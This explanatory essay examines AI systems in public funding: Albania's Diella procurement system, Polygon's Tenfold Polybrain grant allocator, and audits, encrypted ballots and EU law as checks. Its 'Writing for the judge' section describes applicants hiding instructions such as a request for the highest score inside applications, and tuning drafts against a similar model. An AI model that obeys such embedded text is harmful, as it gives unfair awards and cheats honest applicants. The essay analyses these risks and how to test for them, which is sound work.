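AI-drafted ballots and predicted votes still feed into a vote, but in two cases organisers presented an AI system as an impartial judge that would decide awards without one. The cases are Albania's public procurement, where companies bid for government contracts, and a grant programme of the Polygon blockchain. In Albania, officials still make the decisions. At Polygon, the AI seems to have had more influence, but it is unclear how much. No public evidence so far shows that either system made awards fairer.

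### What Albania announced

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that he put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, said the system would assess each bid independently and objectively.

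The government soon described Diella's role more modestly. On 18 September, Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. According to Fortune (2025), its speech described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them".

*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's state IT agency, AKSHI, built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government later gave it ministerial rank. Diella has the face of an actor named Bisha, who told DW that she sometimes worried about what her digital double would say, including in parliament. Someone may write Diella's speeches for it, so they reveal little about what the software can do.

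Diella also received no legal powers of its own. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the decrees made the prime minister directly responsible for Diella, and Rama told parliament that it was part of his responsibilities.

### A minister that isn't one in law

Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two presidential decrees. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers that had no basis in the constitution or existing law. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court stressed that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability.

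The court published its full reasoning a month later. As quoted in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it found that Diella is a program without legal capacity, used to process data in tenders, and is legally neither a minister nor a ministry. The rules on who may become a minister and which other positions a minister may hold therefore don't apply to it. Two judges dissented because they considered the provisions incompatible with the constitution.

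The government won the case, but the court found that the decrees created no new powers or structures, which contradicts the government's own announcement. That finding should make it harder for an official to blame Diella for a bad award. The court did not decide how much of an official's judgement a program may replace in a tender, because it held that the decrees were not the kind of general rule it could review in the abstract.

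### The promise and the results

According to Tirfax News, Rama also said in 2025 that AI would handle 95% of the procurement process and that the system, developed with Microsoft, would be fully operational by the end of 2026. The government has since postponed the deadline. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice apparently from 2026, the economy minister gives autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

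On 17 November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. His speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, contains the most detailed plan so far. Each business would have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of each contract's maximum price, and the examination and evaluation of bids, but officials would still make the decisions.

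Rama told the same audience that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, page by page, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would handle some procurement processes.

There is no public sign that Diella has decided any tenders, so nobody can yet say whether it reduces corruption. Rama did present favourable figures for procurement as a whole. Contracts negotiated directly, without an open call, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania has made progress, but most of it must have come before Diella. Rama presented the new system as a continuation of earlier reforms.

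The government could find out more by introducing the system in some ministries a year before others, choosing them at random. If corruption had been raising prices, the first group should pay less than the second for similar goods. Without this comparison, the government couldn't tell whether a drop in prices came from the system or from the new central purchasing body that Albania is introducing at the same time.

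### The inquiry into the agency that built it

Special prosecutors are investigating AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, for allegedly treating bidders unequally as part of a structured criminal group. They suspect that the criteria in several high-value tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that by October 2026 a court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report twice a month and a ban on leaving the country.

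These are suspicions about people at the agency, not about anything Diella produced. Sula (2026) goes much further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. The reported suspicions don't establish such a plan, and a government can want both a useful tool and good publicity.

The alleged method is more relevant to Diella than the irony that the agency behind it is under investigation. Suppose three firms offer to install street lighting for 80, 85 and 100. An official who wants the third firm to win adds a requirement that bidders must have completed five similar contracts in the past two years, which only that firm has done. An evaluator who can't be bribed will still correctly reject the two cheaper bids, and the public will pay 20 more than it needed to. An AI system that only judges bids would not prevent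 this.

Rama's plan to have Diella supervise the specifications is therefore more promising than the original idea of an incorruptible judge. Software could compare each requirement with those in thousands of earlier tenders and flag any that only one firm is likely to meet. But somebody has to decide what counts as suspicious, and whoever maintains the software could exempt certain tenders. If AKSHI does this work, the government will rely on it to detect the kind of rigging that prosecutors suspect its former director of.

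### Polygon's AI allocator

Polygon launched the second season of its community grants in January 2025 with 35 million POL, its own cryptocurrency (Polygon, 2025). Under the rules in its *Grants Season 2 Overview*, up to 15 million of this would go through independent allocators, organisations that each choose projects in their own field.

One of these programmes, Tenfold Polybrain, used an AI system to choose grant recipients. In the *Tenfold Polybrain S2 Grant Program Thread*, its operators call it the first AI grant allocator program and say they wanted to test whether an AI can allocate grants effectively. The programme selected ten teams, and each could receive 40,000 POL in stages as it reached agreed milestones. The ten grants could total 400,000 POL, less than 3% of the allocators' total. The selected projects included a WhatsApp assistant for people new to Polygon, a tool that checks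 new joke cryptocurrencies for risks, and an automated delegate that would vote in online organisations.

Five of the ten teams dropped out before completing their milestones. The operators said the reasons included fraud, a failed identity check due to a complicated legal structure, and changes of plan, such as moving to another blockchain.

The operators report "a lot of success" in identifying fraudulent applications and in finding good ones that people had overlooked, but they give no figures for either. Judging the fraud claim requires at least the share of fraudulent applications the AI caught and the share of flagged applications that were honest. If the AI flagged 18 of 20 fraudulent applications along with 18 honest ones, it would have caught 90% of the fraud, but half of the applicants it flagged would have done nothing wrong. The operators' list of reasons also shows that at least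 one fraudulent team got through the selection. Paying by milestones was a sensible precaution because it limits how much such a team can take.

To test the second claim, the operators could have asked a human panel to rank the same applications without seeing the AI's choices. They could then have funded some projects that only the AI picked and some that only the panel picked, and compared the results. The ten grants alone can't show whether the claim is true, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

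Even the amount of work completed is a poor guide to the AI's judgement. One team, Reframe Megamind, received 20,000 of its 40,000 POL and couldn't finish because POL's price had collapsed. Human allocators had unfinished projects too. Crossmint, another allocator in the same season, had assigned 568,000 POL to eight projects at the time of its report but had paid out only 170,000, about 30%.

The operators published the full applications and the AI's evaluations, which is more than many grant committees do. This lets outsiders judge whether an evaluation is reasonable. However, the operators don't explain in the thread how the AI scored applications, how the scores led to the final ten, or whether people could overrule it, so readers can't tell whether the AI or a person made the final choice. There is also no sign of an independent check.

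### Writing for the judge

Applicants have a strong incentive to find out what an AI judge likes. In Gitcoin's article *AI Agents and Public Goods*, Kevin Owocki (2026) quotes Buterin's warning that if AI allocates money, "people will inevitably start hacking the algorithm". Owocki also expects applicants to work towards whatever the AI measures instead of towards real benefits. He doesn't test these claims, and evidence on AI judges of grant proposals in particular is limited.

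Experiments on similar tasks give reason to take the risk of manipulation seriously. In Yang and colleagues' study of city projects, the order of the list swayed one model. People can also slant AI-written consensus statements with text written for that purpose, though defences help. Such text could also sway an AI grant judge, because a language model receives both the organisers' instructions and the application as text. It may treat a sentence in the application, such as a request for the highest score, as an instruction.

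An applicant can also gain without trickery, by writing a better proposal. Suppose the tenth-best application scores 82 and gets the last grant, while another scores 80. If better writing adds three points, the lower-scoring applicant wins 40,000 POL with exactly the same project. Human reviewers like good writing too, but an applicant can usually submit a proposal to them only once. With an AI judge, the applicant can score fifty drafts with a similar model and submit the one that scores highest.

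Publishing the evaluations makes this easier, because the documents that let outsiders check Polybrain's reasoning also show the next applicants which phrases earned praise. Organisers could measure the problem before a round by giving the AI several versions of the same proposal, some plain, some polished and some with an instruction hidden in the text. If the scores differ by more than the usual gap between winners and losers, the AI isn't ready to choose winners.

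Albania's plan is less exposed to this kind of manipulation, at least where Diella would rely on public registers, because a company can polish its description of a bridge much more easily than it can change its tax record. But any part of a bid that the system judges from free text, such as a work plan, could be manipulated in the same way as a grant application.

### Who holds the discretion now?

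The best argument for replacing officials with software is that a program cannot be bribed and has no relatives to favor. It can also apply the same test to every bid. If it takes certificates directly from public registers, no clerk can lose a rival bidder's documents. Guarding one program may also be easier than watching officials in every ministry. Human officials get tired, and some may be dishonest, as the allegations against AKSHI's former director suggest.

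These are good reasons to use software for checking documents and comparing prices, but they don't remove discretion from the process.

| Decision | Albania, as planned in November 2026 | Tenfold Polybrain |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a good bid or project | Officials, with Diella supervising the specifications | Not explained |
| How the AI works | Whoever builds and maintains Diella | The operators |
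| Who wins | Officials, with advice from Diella | The AI, but any human override is unclear |
| Whether the winner gets paid | Not explained | The operators, who check milestones |

In Albania, an official who evaluates bids would lose some influence, while the people who write the criteria and maintain the software would gain it. At Polygon, power over grants moved from a committee to the operators who set up the AI. The operators may well have used it fairly, but a bribe or favour would now be most effective if offered to them.

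Owocki asks who is responsible when an AI makes a bad funding decision, and suggests its developers, the organisation that deployed it and the community that set its limits as possible answers. In Albania, the court has ruled out holding the program itself responsible. Polygon's applicants have no such ruling, and the operators' thread doesn't describe a way to appeal.

Rama promised that losing bidders could check the process by hand, which would help them detect some kinds of interference, such as an incorrectly entered price or a lowered score. But the two cheaper lighting firms would find only that the system had correctly applied a requirement they failed to meet. To challenge the award, they would need to know who added the requirement and why.

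## Checks on a broker: recounts, audits, secret ballots and law

A test of one stage of a funding decision often misses interference at another, so a group needs several tests. The manual check that Albania has promised losing bidders has this limitation.

| What the broker controls | Useful test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects reach the ballot | Swap tests, random review of rejections | One project rejected on purpose |
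| Cost estimates | Comparison with the final bills | Errors in the current round |
| Project descriptions | Residents rate original and AI-edited texts | Shifts too small for the sample |
| Records of what people want | Participants check their own entries | Entries that nobody checks |
| The count | Published ballots and open code | Everything before the vote |
| Awards | Published reasons, appeals | Criteria written to suit one applicant |

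### Repeating the count

The count is the easiest stage to check. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) presents Pabulib, a public library of data from over 650 participatory budgeting votes. Most took place in Poland, where the law requires major cities to spend at least 0.5% of their budgets this way. The library later grew to about 1,200 votes, according to Damle and Faltings. Each vote is stored as a plain text file that lists the budget, the projects with their costs, and every ballot. The team also released free code that applies several counting rules to these files, and a website where people can upload a file and compare the results.

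If the nine residents published their ballots and prices in this form, anyone could confirm within seconds that the greedy rule funds N1 and N2. But they would need to know the exact rule. When Faliszewski and colleagues pooled the projects of all districts in each Polish city, equal shares without a completion step spent 32% of the money on average. Raising voters' virtual budgets increased this to 98%. A broker that promises only "equal shares" can therefore choose between very different lists of projects after seeing the ballots.

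A recount also can't show whether the broker invented or lost ballots. Nor would it show that officials had struck out N2, because a Pabulib file begins after they have screened the proposals. Cities could publish rejected proposals too, with dated reasons and every version of each cost estimate.

### A swap test with numbers

Auditors use swap tests to look for bias in the earlier stages. They change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a project's name, its place in a list or the style of its description, and see whether the AI system's answer changes.

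Suppose an AI system decides which proposals go forward, and auditors suspect that it favours the North. They take 1,200 old proposals and make two copies of each, identical except that one names a northern street and the other a southern street.

| System's decision | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Accepts both copies | 588 |
| Rejects both copies | 540 |
| Accepts only the northern copy | 48 |
| Accepts only the southern copy | 24 |

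The system accepts 53% of the northern copies and 51% of the southern ones. The evidence for this tilt comes from the 72 proposals on which the two decisions differ, of which 48 were accepted only as northern copies and 24 only as southern ones. If the district made no difference, about 36 would fall on each side, with a typical deviation of about 4. A split as uneven as 48 to 24 would then occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests.

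The number of proposals needed is roughly

n = 7.84 × s / d²

Here d is the tilt and s is the share of proposals on which the two decisions differ. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real tilt and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.06, n is 1,176. If the auditors used different proposals for the two districts, they would need about 9,800 per district, because ordinary differences between proposals would obscure the tilt.

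A town with 200 proposals would expect a split of about 8 to 4, and 12 cases are too few to prove anything. It could pool its proposals with those of other towns that use the same system.

Tsirtsis and colleagues did a similar audit of X's "Explain this post" feature, but they compared real posts from the two sides of the abortion debate instead of altered copies. They ran the feature five times on each of 78 posts and collected 1,170 statements from Grok. Grok supported one side's posts more often by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38. This was enough to establish a large slant, but they would have needed roughly 50 times as many posts to narrow the margin of error to two points.

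The same researchers also tested their measuring method in their rewriting experiments by adding ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions. The measured slant moved in the expected directions. Auditors of a funding process could likewise instruct a copy of the system to favour the North slightly and see whether their test detects it.

A swap test detects only the bias it was designed to find. If the system marks down short or hesitant writing, swapping street names won't reveal this, even if southerners write that way more often. Some swaps produce nonsense, such as a harbour in a district without water. An operator who knows when the audit will happen can use a different version of the system that day. Auditors should therefore mix test proposals into a live round and require the operator to record the model version and instructions behind every decision.

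### Repeated runs and rival models

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which lets an operator choose among them. If a project makes the shortlist in 20% of runs, an operator who runs the model ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one list that includes it, and can publish only that list. To prevent this, the group should fix the number of runs and the method of combining them in advance, then publish every run. Repeated runs won't expose a consistent bias, however, because it will be present in all of them.

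Comparing rival models has a related weakness, because models that lean the same way can agree on a mistake. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar slants across models and think overlapping training data may be the reason. Disagreements between models are more useful than agreement, because human reviewers can use them to decide which cases to examine first.

### Checks by people

When an AI system turns conversations into ballots, each participant can check the view it recorded for them. Tampering can be detected even if most people don't check. If a broker alters 20 of 5,000 records at random and 10% of residents check theirs, there is an 88% chance that at least one will see an altered record. But a dishonest broker would alter the records of people who never log in, and could dismiss a single complaint as a misunderstanding. It could also show residents the right record and count a different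 one.

Random human review is good at catching common mistakes. Suppose a filter rejects 900 proposals, 45 of them wrongly. A random sample of 60 rejections has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. If the operator has deliberately rejected just one good project, the chance of finding it falls to about 7%. An appeal is better in that case, since the proposer knows the project is missing. Reviewers should decide before they see the system's answer, or they may simply agree with it.

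Dividing up the work makes deliberate steering harder. Raising the price of N2 from 45 to 46 helps the South only because of how people vote, so whoever estimates costs shouldn't have access to ballots or predictions of them. Ideally, different people or suppliers would handle screening, descriptions, counting and complaints. In Deep Funding, by contrast, one modeller's work influenced which projects entered, their opening prices and the advice to jurors. Separation doesn't protect against a shared bias if all the suppliers use the same underlying model. It also costs money, but even a small town can send complaints to someone who had no part in the original decision.

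### Encrypted votes in GG24

Published ballots help auditors, but they can also help people who buy votes. Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), a voting system that runs on Ethereum, hides the ballots. Gitcoin's GG24 used it in a funding round for privacy software.

A voter encrypts a ballot so that only a coordinator can read it, then posts it on the blockchain. The voter can replace the ballot later, or change the digital key that signs it. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the ballots, discards the invalid ones and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is mathematical evidence that the coordinator followed the counting rules, and it reveals nothing about individual ballots.

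Suppose a developer pays Ines to support a project and watches her vote for it. If she has already changed her key in secret, the ballot he sees is invalid, and she can cast a real one later. The developer sees only encrypted messages on the blockchain, so he can't tell whether the vote he paid for counted. As MACI's documentation points out, this gives him less reason to pay.

According to MACI's *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, the system guarantees that not even the coordinator can censor a vote. A dishonest coordinator can't tamper with the count either, according to another version of MACI's documentation. But voters have to trust the coordinator to keep their ballots secret. MACI's developers describe this as a long-standing problem, because a coordinator who can read every vote could work with the bribers. *Adding anonymization to MACI*, a post on an Ethereum research forum,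 proposes a change that would keep votes private even from a dishonest coordinator, though protection against bribery would still depend on the coordinator.

MACI also relies on a separate system to establish who may vote. If one person registers ten times, the proof will show that the coordinator correctly counted all ten ballots. GG24's privacy round received 7,427 votes on 93 projects, according to Gitcoin. The organisers had chosen those projects from 121 applications, and a proof of the count cannot show whether they were right to reject the other 28.

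### Secrecy or a public recount?

Removing names from published ballots doesn't fully prevent vote buying. Suppose someone pays one of the five northerners to approve S1 as well as N1 and N2. If the published file contains exactly one ballot approving all three projects, the buyer can be fairly sure the northerner kept the bargain.

Even large votes are also open to vote buying when ballots are long, because a voter's combination of choices can identify their ballot in the public file. In Warsaw, each voter may approve up to 15 local and 10 citywide projects. A buyer could ask each person to approve the buyer's project plus a different combination of projects that have no chance of winning. Ten such projects allow 1,024 combinations, enough to give a thousand people their own recognisable ballot. A personal code that lets residents find their ballot in the file would make vote buying even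 easier, because they could show the code to a buyer.

Zero-knowledge proofs partly resolve the conflict between secret ballots and audits, since outsiders can verify the announced result without seeing any ballots. But outsiders can't use the proof to answer other questions. Researchers needed the actual ballots to compare equal shares with the greedy rule in Wieliczka, and anyone looking for a suspicious group of identical votes would need them too. Most residents can follow a greedy count themselves, but they would have to trust experts to check the proof.

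Whether to publish or encrypt ballots depends on who stands to gain from buying votes. Few people would pay for votes on benches and playgrounds, so a city can reasonably publish those ballots without names, ages or addresses. Encryption makes more sense for a grant round in which project owners receive the money directly and can share it with voters. But encryption does little good if an AI system has already learned everyone's wishes in conversation, because whoever controls that system can read them.

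### Does the EU AI Act cover participatory budgeting?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, bias testing, documentation and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a political campaign.

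The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply point 8(b) to European, national, regional and local votes, but do not mention participatory budgeting. An ordinary participatory budgeting vote probably falls outside the rule, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and point 8(b) is meant to protect the right to vote. Cities often run participatory budgets outside their electoral law, and Aarau let people from elsewhere take part. Residents who vote on how to spend public money are still arguably taking part in a local referendum, especially if the result binds the city. A formal local referendum on the same projects would fall within the rule.

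Even in a formal referendum, the rule would cover only some of the broker's tools. An AI system that asks residents about their priorities and recommends matching projects would resemble the voter advice applications that the Commission classes as high-risk. Software that only reads and tallies ballots would be exempt, and so would a neutral chatbot that explains where to vote.

The largest gap is unintended bias. The draft covers a system only if it is specifically intended to affect voters' choices or turnout, regardless of its actual effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that point 8(b) would not apply to the editing tools they studied, because influencing votes isn't the tools' stated purpose. It also wouldn't apply to a model that unintentionally makes cycle lanes sound slightly better than parking. It probably wouldn't cover a filter that removes proposals before voters see them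 either, since the filter's purpose is administrative and voters don't see its output.

In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the detailed examples in the draft guidelines, although it had earlier criticised the focus on intention. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

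### Rules on grants and consultations

Annex III offers little protection to grant applicants. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals receive essential benefits, such as housing support or unemployment pay. The Commission's draft excludes systems that assess only companies' claims for costs. A city's grants for community projects would usually fall outside too, because they aren't essential benefits for individuals.

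The EU AI Act's disclosure rule applies more directly to public consultations. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A city that publishes unreviewed AI summaries of residents' comments would probably have to label them. The Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, goes further by requiring independent audits and access for researchers, but only for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is far more than any city's participation website has.

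The 2026 amendments also make some audits easier by letting organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary and subject to strict safeguards. A city could use such data to check whether its filter rejects more proposals from one ethnic group, which swapping street names might not reveal.

EU rules on settling consumer disputes out of court offer a useful model for appeals. Since amendments in 2025, these rules have required dispute bodies to tell people when they use automated decision-making and to let them request human review of the outcome. A city could give the same rights to anyone whose project an AI system rejects, and write them into its contract with the supplier.
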